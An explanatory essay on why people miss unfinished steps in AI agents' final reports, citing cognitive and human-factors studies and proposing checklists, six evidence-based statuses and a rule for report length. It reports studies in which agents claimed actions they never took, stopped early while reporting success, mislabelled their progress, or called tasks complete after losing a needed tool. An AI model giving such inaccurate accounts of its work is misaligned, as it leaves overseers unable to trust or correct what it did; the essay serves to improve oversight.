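The availability explanation is that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Readers who see the word "battery" think of flat batteries, but they don't think of anything in particular when they see "all other problems". On this account, they underestimate the missing causes because those causes don't occur to them.

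Ambiguity is a different kind of problem, because a cause may fit under more than one heading and a reader who thinks of a missing cause may file it under a branch that is still in the diagram. For example, the reader might count a loose cable as a battery problem when the full diagram would have put it under the starting system.

Readers seem more sensible if credibility explains their mistake. If they assume that a competent person drew the diagram and included all the main causes, they can reasonably conclude that other causes are rare and give "all other problems" a small figure, even though the diagram is misleading.

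To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how believable the story behind the diagram was. They also looked separately at which causes people came up with and how they sorted causes under the headings. Availability was a general source of error, and ambiguity added to the error wherever the causes or headings were unclear. Credibility explained none of the effect, even though participants had definite ideas about what a credible fault tree looks like.

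Two of these results seem to apply directly to agents' reports. An engineer who doesn't think of the messages to the owners can't notice that the report omits them (availability). If the engineer does think of the tests, they may assume that "upgraded" includes them (ambiguity).

The result on credibility is harder to apply. When a colleague writes "All 12 services upgraded", readers usually assume that the colleague would have mentioned a failed test, and they are mostly right. They don't expect the same of a fault tree, which is a general reference diagram. Readers of agents' reports may therefore have a third reason, besides the two that Russo and Kolzow found, to assume that nothing failed when a report mentions no failure.

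A warning that the agent may leave things out could correct misplaced trust, but a reader who can't think of the missing step needs something that brings it to mind, such as the original list of requests. In the car experiment, a warning that the diagram was probably incomplete didn't help the students much.

### How much expertise helps

People who know a subject are better at noticing what is missing. In the bicycle experiment, students took an eight-question test about bicycles. The 91 students with three or fewer correct answers listed, on average, 2.31 of the attributes they had read about and only 1.00 of the others. The 18 students with six or more correct answers listed 2.22 and 1.78, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the study had too few experts for this to be good evidence that they were free of the bias.

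The mechanics still showed much of this bias. A later study of fault trees, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but they too failed to allow fully for the missing branches.

The same study found that experts relied on the causes they could recall, while novices relied on how easy the recalling felt. As a result, people asked for many possible causes gave a lower share to "all other problems" than people asked for only a few. Listing many causes was hard, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there wasn't much left to find.

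It may be a mistake to ask a reader who doesn't know the field to think of ten things the agent could have skipped. The reader will run out of ideas after three or four, and the report may then look more complete than before. A programmer can probably do this exercise for a software upgrade. Someone who has asked an agent to summarise a hundred contracts would get more use from a list of them.

### Where attention goes

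A reader can also miss a step that the report does mention. For example, an engineer who could understand the disclosure about the invoices and payouts tests might still never read it, because it is fourteenth in a list under "Environment notes".

Christopher Wickens, an engineering psychologist, and his colleagues developed a model in the early 2000s to predict where pilots look in a cockpit. It has four terms, whose initials give it the name SEEV:

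attention to a place = (s × salience) − (ef × effort) + (ex × expectancy) + (v × value)

The multipliers s, ef, ex and v set the weight of each term. Wickens built the model for people scanning instruments, so it is more useful for thinking about written reports than for making predictions about them.

Salience is how strongly something draws the eye through its position, contrast, size or wording. A flashing light has a lot, the first line of a report has some, and the fourteenth item in a list where every item is formatted the same way has hardly any.

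Effort is the work of moving one's attention to a place, and it has a minus sign because it discourages people from looking. A pilot may have to turn their head, while the reader of a report has to scroll, open a folded section or switch to the action log. The log of a long job is the best place to find out what happened, but it also takes the most effort to read.

Expectancy is how likely a person thinks they are to find something new by looking in a particular place. Pilots often check instruments whose readings change frequently. An engineer who has seen forty "Environment notes" sections containing only software version numbers has learned to skip the next one.

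Value is how much the information matters for what the person is trying to do. In a shop with customers, information about whether the payouts service works has a very high value. But the engineer uses the heading to decide whether to read the section, and "Environment notes" gives no sign that payouts are at stake.

Expectancy and value are good reasons to look somewhere. Salience and effort can draw attention away from what matters, as when the cheerful first line is easy to see and the test result is at the bottom. All four factors make the reader less likely to notice the buried disclosure.

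An outright omission is even harder to notice, because a reader can go through the whole report without finding any sign of it. Only readers who expect the report to answer a particular question will see that the answer is missing.

### When the reports are usually right

Readers' expectations also depend on their experience with the agent as a whole. People who oversee a machine that usually works tend to check it less than they should, which human-factors researchers call automation complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010).

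In a typical experiment, participants steer a simple flight simulator and manage its fuel by hand while an automatic system monitors the engine gauges and corrects problems. Occasionally the system misses one, and the participants are supposed to catch it. They catch fewer of these failures when the system's reliability stays constant than when it varies. When monitoring the gauges is their only task, they catch most of the failures.

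Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. An engineer running ten agents at once is working under the conditions that produce complacency.

Checking less can be reasonable. If an agent's reports have been right 99 times out of 100, reading every log would waste most of the engineer's day. But the wrong report looks like the others, so an engineer who doesn't read the logs can miss it.

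People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even when they look as hard as they can. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for tools in cluttered pictures, somewhat like X-ray images of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People give up each search sooner when they rarely find anything.

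Haste may explain part of this effect. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that it largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer. In later experiments with more realistic luggage images, people still missed many targets, so a second look seems to help with only some rare targets.

Finding a tool in a picture isn't the same as finding a gap in a report, so the percentages won't carry over, but readers probably do miss a larger share of gaps when gaps are rarer. Suppose Wolfe and colleagues' rates did apply to 100 reports. If half of them had buried disclosures, the reader would miss 7% of those 50, or between three and four. If only one report had a buried disclosure, the reader would miss it 30% of the time, or 0.3 on average. As agents improved, the reader would therefore miss far fewer gaps in total, but would be more likely to miss each one that remained and less prepared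 for it.

Most of the OverclaimBench reports that mentioned no gap came from incomplete reviews, so readers can't yet assume that a long review is complete just because its report mentions no gap. A developer whose agent mostly makes small edits may have found its reports much more reliable, and may then trust its report on a 240-file review just as much.

### What users of agents find hard to notice

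The spot checks that developers described to Dhanorkar and colleagues fit the attention model, since a diff or a closing summary is easy to reach and usually contains information.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked users directly which failures are hard to notice. They began with 163,487 posts from Reddit forums about AI agents, used a language model to help find 6,623 descriptions of agents behaving in ways their users hadn't expected, and sorted these into 23 kinds of failure. Of these descriptions, 10.3% were about agents that reported actions they hadn't taken, and 4.5% about agents that stopped before the task was done. One user discovered only later that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, despite reporting otherwise.

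In July and August 2026, 73 experienced users of agents took part in a survey. Before seeing the researchers' 23 categories of failure, each described a time an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific failure of the sort the researchers meant, and their answers covered 14 of the categories. Each participant then read about five categories, each illustrated with a short story, and said whether each had ever happened to them. Every one of the 23 had happened to at least one participant. Thirteen of the 16 people who read about agents that flatter or apologise too much had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it before seeing the categories.

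How often people recalled a kind of failure was unrelated to how many recognised it after reading about it. This closely resembles the fault-tree result. Experienced users who try to list what an agent might have got wrong will think of a small and unrepresentative part of what they have seen.

Participants also rated each of the 23 kinds of failure from 1 to 5 on how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). The failures rated both serious and hard to notice included reporting actions that never happened, bypassing a security control, and taking a consequential step without asking.

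Stopping early, by contrast, got a severity rating of only 2.35, significantly lower than the other kinds. People seem not to mind unfinished work very much when they know about it. An engineer who knows that the agent stopped after nine services can send it back to do the other three. The rating for false reports suggests that people mind much more when they don't know the work is unfinished.

People who had experienced a failure rated it about half a point easier to notice than people who considered it plausible but hadn't experienced it. Experience may teach people what to look for, or some people who said they had never experienced a failure may have missed it when it happened. Across the 23 kinds of failure, more people had experienced the ones that were rated easier to notice, which fits both explanations.

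These ratings are participants' opinions about how easy the failures would be to notice. The study didn't test whether anyone would notice them. Participants read a description of each failure before judging how easy it would be to spot, and most things look easier to spot once someone has pointed them out. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure. About three-quarters of the participants worked in software engineering or research, and all of them had used agents before, so less experienced users may well find these failures harder to notice.

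Mittal and colleagues also asked what people would do differently after each failure. For false reports and similar failures, many proposed checking the agent's work by hand. One participant, whose agent had changed more than it should have, resolved to "always review diffs before committing rather than trusting the agent's summary". Reviewing diffs is a good way to catch unrequested edits, but it won't catch a step the agent skipped.

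## Establishing what was and was not done before the report is written

To find a skipped step, a reader has to compare the record of the agent's work with a list of what the user asked for. Writing that list before the agent starts works better than writing it after the report, because reading "All 12 services upgraded" influences which steps an engineer thinks of. It also works better to determine the status of every item before the agent writes its report.

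### From request to list

For the payment job, the list has 36 items, three for each of the 12 services, such as "run the tests for refunds" and "tell the owner of payouts about the change". An item is small enough when one piece of evidence can show whether it was done. "Notify the owners" is too big, because an agent that had messaged seven of them could call it either done or not done.

It helps to write down at the same time what evidence would show that each item was done. For "run the tests for refunds", that is output showing that the test program ran to the end. Doing this also reveals which requests are too vague. No evidence could settle whether "make sure nothing breaks" was done, so the engineer has to decide whether it means passing tests, a trial payment or a week with real customers and no problems.

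The list of items to check should come from the request, not from the agent's plan. A plan includes steps nobody asked for, such as reading the old code, and may leave out some that the user requested. A language model can draft the list, but someone should compare the draft with the request, because models sometimes add steps that aren't in the source text.

Once work starts, the agent shouldn't be able to delete anything from the list. Agents often abandon planned steps, and an agent that can delete items is likely to remove those steps from the list too. If the agent decides that the owners don't need to know about the upgrade, the 12 messages stay on the list with its reason beside them. The agent can add items, and some tasks require it. A request to "fix every failing test" starts as a single item, finding the failing tests, and the agent adds an item for each one it finds.

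Even a careful list can hide an omission, as the incomplete diagrams of why a car won't start did. If the engineer had forgotten to ask for messages to the owners, the list would have had 24 items, and a reader who saw all of them ticked would have had no reason to think of the owners.

### Six statuses and the evidence for them

When the agent stops, software can give each item on the list a status, based on the action log or the current state of the system the agent worked on. Six statuses cover most jobs.

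| Status | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Done and checked | The log shows the step, and a later reading or test confirms its result | The agent changed the library version, and the service's files now name the new version |
| Done but unchecked | The log shows that the step ran without an error, but nothing confirms its result | A command to send a message returned no error, and nobody knows whether the message arrived |
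| Partly done | The log or the system shows a result for some of the item | The agent opened 60 pages of a 100-page contract |
| Failed | The log shows an attempt that ended in an error, or a check shows the wrong result | The tests ran and three of them failed |
| Not attempted | The complete log contains no call that could have carried out the step | The log contains no call that sends a message |
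| Awaiting a result | The log shows that the step started, and its result doesn't exist yet | A test run on another server will finish overnight |

An item with no evidence of work stays on the list, marked "not attempted" if the log is complete. A log is complete only if it includes the tool calls of any subagents. If part of the log is missing, the item's entry should include a note about the gap, and the item still doesn't count as done.

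"Partly done" is the vaguest of the six, so it is best kept for items that can't sensibly be split further. It also needs a number showing how much was finished, because 60 pages out of 100 and 99 out of 100 call for different decisions.

A check can go out of date. If the agent edits a service after its tests pass, those test results don't cover the final version. Software can detect this by comparing the logged times of the edit and the test run.

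For the payment job, suppose that software reads the library version from each service's files after the agent's last edit. The 36 items then have these statuses:

| Requested step | Services | Items | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade the library | All 12 | 12 | Done and checked | Each service's files name the new version |
| Run the tests | Nine services | 9 | Done and checked | The test program ran to the end and every test passed |
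| Run the tests | Refunds | 1 | Failed | The test program ran to the end and reported failures |
| Run the tests | Invoices, payouts | 2 | Failed | The test program stopped during setup, before the first test |
| Tell the owner | All 12 | 12 | Not attempted | The log contains no call that sends a message |

The agent carried out 22 of the 36 items and didn't carry out the other 14. One of the 22 had a failing result. The statement "All 12 services upgraded" describes only the first row of the table.

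The three failed items show why a status needs its evidence beside it. The tests for refunds found a problem, so an engineer should look at the refunds code. The tests for invoices and payouts never started, so they didn't check any code, and the engineer should look at the test setup. A designer could add a seventh status for steps that never started, but readers would have to learn it, and a few words of evidence make the same distinction.

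"Done and checked" in the first row covers only the upgrade itself, not the outcome claim that the services work with the new version.

A job that consists of renaming one file doesn't need a table like this, only a one-line list that takes a few seconds to write. The 36 items here also take less work than their number suggests, because one rule for each step (read the version, read the test output, search the log for messages) covers all 12 services.

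### Assumptions and substitutions

An item can be done and checked and still not be what the user wanted. Suppose the engineer asked for "the latest version" of the library when the candidates were a well-tested 5.4 and a 6.0 released last week. The agent picks 6.0, and every upgrade passes its check. The guess belongs in a separate list of assumptions, with an entry such as "I took 'latest version' to mean 6.0, not 5.4, for all 12 services." One entry is easier to notice than the same remark beside 12 items, and the engineer only has to confirm or correct it once.

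A substitution is something the agent did in place of what the user asked for. For example, if a payment company's test server is down, the agent may run a service's tests against a simulated one. Even if the tests pass, they don't show whether the service works with the company's own server, which is what the engineer wanted to know. The item's status still depends on the original request, so here it is "partly done" at best, and the substitution goes on the separate list with the reason for it. When the agents that Guo and colleagues tested answered from the wrong file, an entry naming both files would have warned the reader.

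The log usually shows substitutions, because the file or command it records differs from the one in the item, but it often doesn't show assumptions. The agent has to supply those, and it makes sense to have it record each assumption as it makes it rather than at the end of the job.

### A command sent and a result reached

The difference between "done but unchecked" and "done and checked" had serious consequences at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979.

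That morning, pressure rose in the cooling system of the plant's second reactor, and a relief valve opened, as it should. When the pressure fell again, the valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. The same valve had stuck open a year earlier, and the plant had then installed a light in the control room to help operators with this problem. But the light showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close, not whether the valve had closed.

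The operators relied on the light and believed the valve was shut. The leak went on for more than two hours. Emergency pumps had started automatically, but the operators thought the system was filling up with water and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor's core lost its covering of water and was severely damaged.

The light was only one cause. The official inquiry concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone. It also criticised their training and the emergency procedures, and found that more than 100 alarms had gone off early in the accident with no way to pick out the important ones. Other instruments showed signs of the leak, but the operators didn't act on them because they believed the valve had closed. A wrong status can lead any reader to mistake the evidence against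 it for a fault somewhere else.

Much of an agent's log consists of entries that show the agent issued a command but not whether the command had the intended effect. When an agent runs a command to send a message, the reply may be "queued", which means that the mail program has accepted the message. When it deploys a new version of a service, the command may finish without an error while the service crashes a minute later. Such entries justify reporting a step as "done but unchecked". Reporting it as "done and checked" requires a direct check of the result, such as querying the running service for its version.

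Checking the state of the system also reveals steps that the agent has undone. Suppose an agent upgrades the library in the invoices service, has trouble with the tests, and restores an older copy of the folder to start over. The log still contains a successful upgrade, but the service is back on the old version. Software can detect this by reading the version after the agent's last action, whereas searching the log for an upgrade command would wrongly mark the item as done.

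### Results that arrive after the work has ended

Hospitals have studied the problem of test results that arrive too late for the report. When a patient goes home, a hospital doctor writes a discharge summary for the doctor who takes over. Like an agent's final report, it describes work the reader didn't see. Some test results are often still pending, and the summary should list them.

*Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge* (2026) describes what can happen otherwise. The night before a child was due to go home, a doctor ordered a urine culture, a test that grows any bacteria in the sample, because the child reported pain when urinating. Because of a miscommunication, the team that sent the child home didn't know about the test. The culture grew a large number of bacteria, and nobody followed it up. Several days later the child came back with an infection severe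 enough to need intensive care, but recovered fully.

Hospital discharge summaries usually leave out tests whose results are still pending. One study examined the records of 668 patients who left two large American teaching hospitals with at least one result pending. Their summaries mentioned 16% of the 2,927 pending tests. Only a quarter of the summaries mentioned any, and 13% listed them all. Experienced doctors did no better than junior ones.

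One remedy is to make the writer fill in a box. *Using Computerized Provider Order Entry to Enforce Documentation of Tests* (Cadwallader, Asirwa and colleagues, 2012) describes a hospital where doctors couldn't finish a summary without either entering the pending tests or selecting "No pending test results". The share of pending tests that the summaries mentioned rose from 12% to 22%. The improvement was larger for tests whose results later called for action. The summaries mentioned none of the 24 such tests before the change and 14 of 28 afterwards. Half were still missing, and Cadwallader and colleagues suggest that doctors may not know about every test their colleagues have ordered. A required box can't fix that, and it lets a doctor who doesn't know of any pending tests state that there are none.

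Discharge summaries omit fewer pending tests when doctors can use a list drawn from the hospital's records. Kantor, Evans and Shieh, in *Pending Studies at Hospital Discharge* (2014), gave doctors at Stanford a tool that automatically produced a list they could import into the summary. The share of pending tests that summaries listed rose from 18% to 43%, although doctors used the tool in only 30% of summaries for patients with pending tests. Of the summaries that used it, 74% listed every pending test, compared with 6% of the others. Doctors who chose to use the tool may have been more careful anyway, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

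The doctors weren't trying to hide anything, but they left out far more than they realized. Kantor and colleagues asked them how often they reported pending tests, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The average answer was 65, far above the rate in the record.

Another hospital included the list in the summary by default. In *Automating a Pending Labs List Into Discharge Summaries*, Aniemeka, Nguyen and colleagues found that the share of summaries listing every pending laboratory test rose from 26.9% to 90.4%. All these studies compared results before and after a change, but at different hospitals and with somewhat different measures, so the sizes of the improvements aren't strictly comparable. Still, it makes sense that asking people to remember helps a little, offering them the record helps more, and inserting the record without asking helps most.

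For an agent's report, the equivalent is software that finds every process in the log that was started but not finished and lists it in the status table. The list will miss any process the log doesn't record. The Stanford tool, for example, didn't retrieve pending X-rays and scans, so the hospital had to build a second tool for those.

Listing a pending result doesn't ensure that anyone will look at it. Aniemeka and colleagues found no significant change in how often later medical notes recorded the results, even though the summaries had become far more complete. An item marked "awaiting a result" should therefore include where the result will appear and who will read it. For example, "Payouts tests finish at about 6 p.m. on the build server, and nobody will get an alert if they fail" is more useful than "Payouts tests still running" because the engineer knows when and where to check.

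### Can agents label their own progress?

Letting the agent fill in the table would take less effort than having software work out the statuses. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested how well agents do this with only four stage labels.

The researchers used an existing test suite in which an agent serves simulated customers of a phone company. They added one instruction, which was to end every message to the customer with a tag stating that the agent was still gathering information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had completed the task. A program worked out the right tag from the state of the phone company's system before looking at the agent's answer. If the agent hadn't changed anything yet, the program accepted either of the first two tags, because the system's state didn't show which one was right.

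Of the 11 models that did the full set of tasks, four left out the tag at least 90% of the time. The other seven nearly always included one, though not always the right one. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the right tag more than 90% of the time before they had changed anything, and almost 90% of the time after they had finished. When they had started making changes but not finished, GPT-4.1 was right only 5.8% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 11.5%.

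Most of these mid-task errors were out-of-date tags. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the wrong tags named a stage the agent had already left, and only 10–18% marked the task complete too early. An out-of-date tag can still do harm. An engineer who sees "ready to act" may stop the agent, believing nothing has changed, when half of the services already have the new library.

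Some newer models had the opposite pattern.

| Model | Right tag mid-task | Right tag after completion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.7% | 63.6% |

The table's figures for GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6 Astra are generous because the researchers first removed the data format that both models had wrapped around their tags. The original scoring rules rejected wrapped tags, so Astra, which wrapped them in every reply, scored zero at every stage. Software that expects a plain tag would also have failed to read them.

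Once a task was complete, no tag could be too optimistic, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 often labelled finished work as unfinished. Part of the reason may be a disagreement about what "completed" means. The test counts some tasks as complete when the agent hands the customer over to a human colleague. Astra never used the "completed" tag after a handover, perhaps because the customer still had the problem. In other tasks, it used the tag only after the customer had written something like "thanks" or "it works". Wang and colleagues don't claim that caution caused this, but waiting for the customer's confirmation would be sensible. None of the four tags meant "done but unchecked", which might have been the accurate label.

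### Attempts to improve the tags

The researchers also wrote 12 scripted scenarios so that every model had to report at the same points in the same conversations. In one, the user asks an agent to move a meeting and then notify the participants, and a report is due after the first step. Six of the seven models in the main comparison did significantly worse on reports due before the end of the task than on those due at the end, by 29 to 89 percentage points. Here, the agents often left the tag out or went straight on to the next tool call when they should have reported, and these failures were a bigger problem than wrong tags.

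Wang and colleagues then tried several changes:

- They stated the true stage in the agent's instructions, so that it only had to copy it. For the six models with a significant gap, this closed at most about a sixth of it.
- They replaced the four tags with one that never changed, which removed the need to judge the stage at all. This did not generally help either.
- They put a reminder at the end of the conversation, just before the agent's answer. Agents left out fewer tags but made tool calls in place of reports as often as before. The best improvement for any model was 9.3 points.
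- They switched on the models' extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate thoughts before answering. In the four models where they could confirm that this had worked, the results moved by between −12.5 and +7.5 points.

These results suggest that instructions like these won't make an agent's running account reliable. Agents did much better when they only had to end their last reply with a fixed marker, which they did 99% of the time. But the task was complete in those conversations, so the result shows that agents remember to add the marker, but not whether they would leave it out if the task were unfinished.

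In a more worrying experiment for unfinished steps, the researchers took away a tool that the agent needed for the remaining step and stated that another system was responsible for that step. Although the step was still undone, the share of reports claiming that the task was complete rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. The researchers made both changes together, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. In the payment job, an agent that can't send messages and reads that "announcements go through the platform team" would be in much the same position. It might well call the job complete even though no owner has been told anything.

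All of this evidence is about which stage a whole task had reached, in short conversations with scripted or simulated users, and most of the models ran with little or no extended reasoning. An agent that fills in 36 rows after finishing, with its log available, has a different job and may do it better, but this needs testing because the four-stage version was much simpler.

### Who should set the status

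Software often relies on the agent's own report of whether a task is finished. Wang and colleagues examined 17 popular toolkits for building agents and found that 13 normally decide whether to continue or stop from a signal that the model generates. They chose the toolkits for coverage, so 13 out of 17 isn't an estimate for all software, but the practice is common.

Having a second language model read the log and judge whether the agent succeeded is a poor replacement for checking the system itself. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that agents claimed success in 45–48% of their failures in some kinds of task, but in only 3% of their failures in phone-company tasks like those above. Even with the full task description, none of five judging models scored above 0.65 at telling the false claims from the true ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.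 The judges tended to go by how confidently the agent ended the conversation, and in a second set of tasks by how much it had done.

It is safer to have software set the status wherever the log or the system is enough to determine it, and to have the agent supply the rest. The agent can explain why the payouts tests didn't start, point to the log entry that supports an item, and list its assumptions. It can also dispute a status. If the files show the new library version but the agent describes the upgrade as unfinished, the agent may be wrong, as the newest models often were at the end of a task, or it may know about a problem that the check doesn't cover. The table can keep the status from the record and show the disagreement next to it.

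For some items, no record can show whether the work was done correctly. A log can show that an agent opened all hundred contracts and wrote a summary of each, but not that the summaries are right. They are "done but unchecked" until some of them have been compared with the contracts, either by a person or with a separate test that has known answers, even if the agent says it has double-checked them.

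## Deciding how long the report should be

Once every step of the payment job has a status, someone still has to decide how much of the 36-item table to include in the final report. Readers can miss an unfinished step if the report is too short or too long. "All 12 services upgraded" omits the failed refunds tests. A report with one sentence per step, in the order of the table, doesn't mention them until its 22nd sentence, after 12 upgrades and nine passing test runs, and by then many readers will have stopped reading.

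### How much a reader can take in

The usual argument for short reports is that long ones cause information overload. Eppler and Mengis (2003), in *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations*, reviewed 97 articles on overload from marketing, accounting and other management fields. By the definition they call classic, overload occurs when a task requires more information than a person can process in the time available. A 900-word report would then overload an engineer who has two minutes to read it, but not one who has an afternoon.

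According to many of these articles, people's decisions improve as they receive more information, up to a point, and then get worse. Past that point, people leave the extra information out of their decisions and find it harder to set priorities and recall what they read earlier.

Eppler and Mengis write that researchers debated this curve but finally confirmed it. "Confirmed" seems too strong. Much of the early evidence came from Jacoby and colleagues' studies of shoppers, which Malhotra and others disputed. Hahn and colleagues later found that people without time pressure kept making better decisions as they got more information, and that the curve appeared only when people had to hurry.

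An engineer with ten jobs running is in a hurry, so the curve probably applies to many readers of agents' reports. But it doesn't provide a word limit, because its peak depends on how much time people have, how used they are to heavy loads, and how new, ambiguous or complex the information is.

### Annual reports that few investors compare

Public companies in the United States have to file an annual report, called a 10-K, with the securities regulator. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018) studied the annual and quarterly reports filed from 1995 to 2014. The average annual report had 44,430 words, not counting tables, and the reports grew about sixfold over the period. The researchers measured how much each report's text differed from the previous year's and then followed the company's share price.

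One of their examples is Baxter, a maker of medical products. In its report for 2008, Baxter warned that its Colleague infusion pumps might lead to "additional charges". In the next report, filed in February 2010, this became "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments", and the word "recall" appeared 50% more often. The share price hardly reacted. About two months later, newspapers reported tighter regulation of such pumps and then a recall of Baxter's, and the price fell by more than 20% in two weeks.

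To see whether this was typical, Cohen and colleagues sorted companies into five groups by how much their reports had changed. They calculated the return from buying shares in the companies with the fewest changes and betting against those with the most. After adjustment for known risks, this strategy earned up to 7% a year, and over 22% when they counted only changes to the risk factors section. Prices moved only later, as the news emerged, rather than when the reports came out, so investors as a group seem to have missed valuable public information.

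The study measures prices, not reading, so inattention is an inference. It also doesn't show that length caused the inattention. Cohen and colleagues suggest length and complexity as possible reasons, but the effect remained after they controlled for report length.

The comparison with agents' reports is also limited because the warnings were in the companies' reports, so they resemble buried disclosures rather than omissions. Companies' reports also have many readers, and a few attentive ones can profit from what the others miss and push the price towards its proper level. An agent's report may have only one reader, with nobody else to correct that person's mistake.

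One finding was that investors noticed changes more easily when the text made the comparison for them, with phrases such as "compared to last year". An agent's report can compare the finished work with the request in the same way. "Nine of 12 services pass their tests" is two words longer than "Nine services pass their tests", and it shows the reader that three don't.

### The slide about the foam

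A short document can also hide a gap in the work. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the space shuttle *Columbia* 82 seconds after launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a computer model and presented the results on slides. The shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

In its report on the accident, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reproduced one of these slides with a critique by Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information. The slide contained only 11 simple sentences, but it spread them over six levels of headings and bullet points. The title read "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which sounds as if the heat-resistant tiles were probably safe. In fact, "conservatism" referred to the choice of test models. The last line gave the volume of the foam as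 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 cubic inches in the tests behind the model. The engineers were therefore applying the model to an object 640 times larger than anything it was based on. (Later analysis put the figure at 400.)

The engineers had disclosed the weakness of their analysis, but at the bottom of the slide and under a reassuring title. Their first briefing took 40 minutes, even after cuts to fit the schedule, and was then reduced to a three-minute item at the meeting of the mission's managers. The board describes information getting "rolled-up" on its way to the top, so that weak signals disappear.

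This is one accident, and the investigators already knew which line on the slide mattered. Nobody can say whether a better slide would have changed the decision. The board also found that the leader of the managers' meeting rushed towards the conclusion that the flight was safe, and that managers had refused the engineers' request for images of the shuttle. People at a briefing can also question the speaker, while someone reading an agent's report alone has to think of a question first.

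### Four engineers and too much text

The evidence closest to agents' reports comes from Catalan and colleagues, who watched four engineers as a coding agent wrote a script for them. As their attention faded, two of the engineers told the agent to continue to the next step while a lot of new text was still on the screen. Afterwards, only two of the four could explain what the script's first function did.

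The engineer who said he wasn't reading all of that was also the one who found a problem. He saw that the output didn't match what he had expected and kept instructing the agent until it did. He could do this because the output was a spreadsheet, which anyone can open and look at. But an engineer can't see from the online shop's code that the tests for payouts never started.

Catalan and colleagues suggest that the volume of text overwhelmed the participants. That is plausible, but the study can't confirm it, because all four participants came from one company and none got a shorter version. The participants also knew the agent, Cline, well, and one explained why he hadn't checked by saying "I trust Cline". Most of the text was a running account of the work, which people may read less carefully than a final report.

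### What research on length is missing

There seems to be no published experiment in which people read a long or a short version of the same agent's report and researchers counted the gaps they noticed. Some studies from 2026 come close, but their readers were language models.

In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), a language model scored 103 summaries written by AI. Longer summaries scored higher for completeness, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.44, so length explained less than a fifth of the variation in completeness scores. Longer summaries also scored very slightly lower for faithfulness to the source. The model read each summary in full, so its scores don't measure whether a patient would read to the end.

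*Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) suggests that a few well-chosen words can help more than extra length. An agent was searching an archive that held 4,772 matching documents, but its search tool returned at most 20. The tool's output began "Found 20 document(s)", and the agent had no way to discover the limit. The researchers rewrote several incomplete messages like this one to state what they covered and what was missing, which cut the agents' unsupported claims by 62 to 92 percentage points over 1,200 runs. The new wording also told the agents how to behave, so disclosure doesn't account for the whole reduction, and people may not react as agents do. Still, "20 of 4,772 documents" is hardly longer than "20 documents", and it makes a false conclusion much harder to reach.

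### What a report costs to read

The cost of length is easy to estimate. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300. For someone who receives 20 reports a day, the daily reading time is:

| Reading speed | 20 reports of 900 words | 20 reports of 150 words |
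|---|---|---|
| 175 words a minute | 103 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 238 words a minute | 76 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 300 words a minute | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |

At the average speed, the shorter reports save 63 minutes a day, or about three minutes per report, which is enough time to look at the test results for one or two services. The difference may be larger, because these speeds are for ordinary prose and people probably read file names and error messages more slowly.

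Few people will spend 76 minutes a day reading reports. They are more likely to skim, and the writer doesn't control which parts they skip. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) similarly argues that the volume of research done by AI may pressure reviewers to work fast and miss more mistakes, but the paper doesn't measure this.

A writer can use the same arithmetic to decide whether to include a sentence. A 20-word sentence takes about five seconds to read. If leaving it out would cause an hour of repairs more than once in about 700 reports, including it saves time overall. A warning that the payouts tests never started easily meets that threshold. A sentence about which files the agent read before it began will almost never save anyone an hour, and it makes the reader more likely to skim past the warning.

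### A rule for length

The length of a report should therefore depend on how many gaps and decisions it has to cover, and not on how many actions the agent took. The report needs:

- a count for each kind of step the user requested, such as "nine of 12 services pass their tests"
- a sentence or two for each separate gap
- a question for each decision the reader has to make

Everything else goes into a second layer, such as a linked page with the full status table, the evidence for each item and the minor assumptions. Gaps with the same cause and remedy count as one, so the 12 missing messages to owners need only one sentence.

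For the payment job, the first layer could be:

> The upgrade is unfinished. All 12 services use the new library, and nine pass their tests. The refunds tests failed, and the invoices and payouts tests never started. I have not told any of the service owners about the change. Should I message them now, or once the other three services pass? The attached table gives the status of all 36 steps.

This report is 59 words long and takes about 15 seconds to read. If the shop had 120 services and the same three problems, the log would be about ten times as long, but only the numbers in the report would need to change. Agents' reports already refer to only about one logged action in eleven, and a good report under this rule may refer to an even smaller share.

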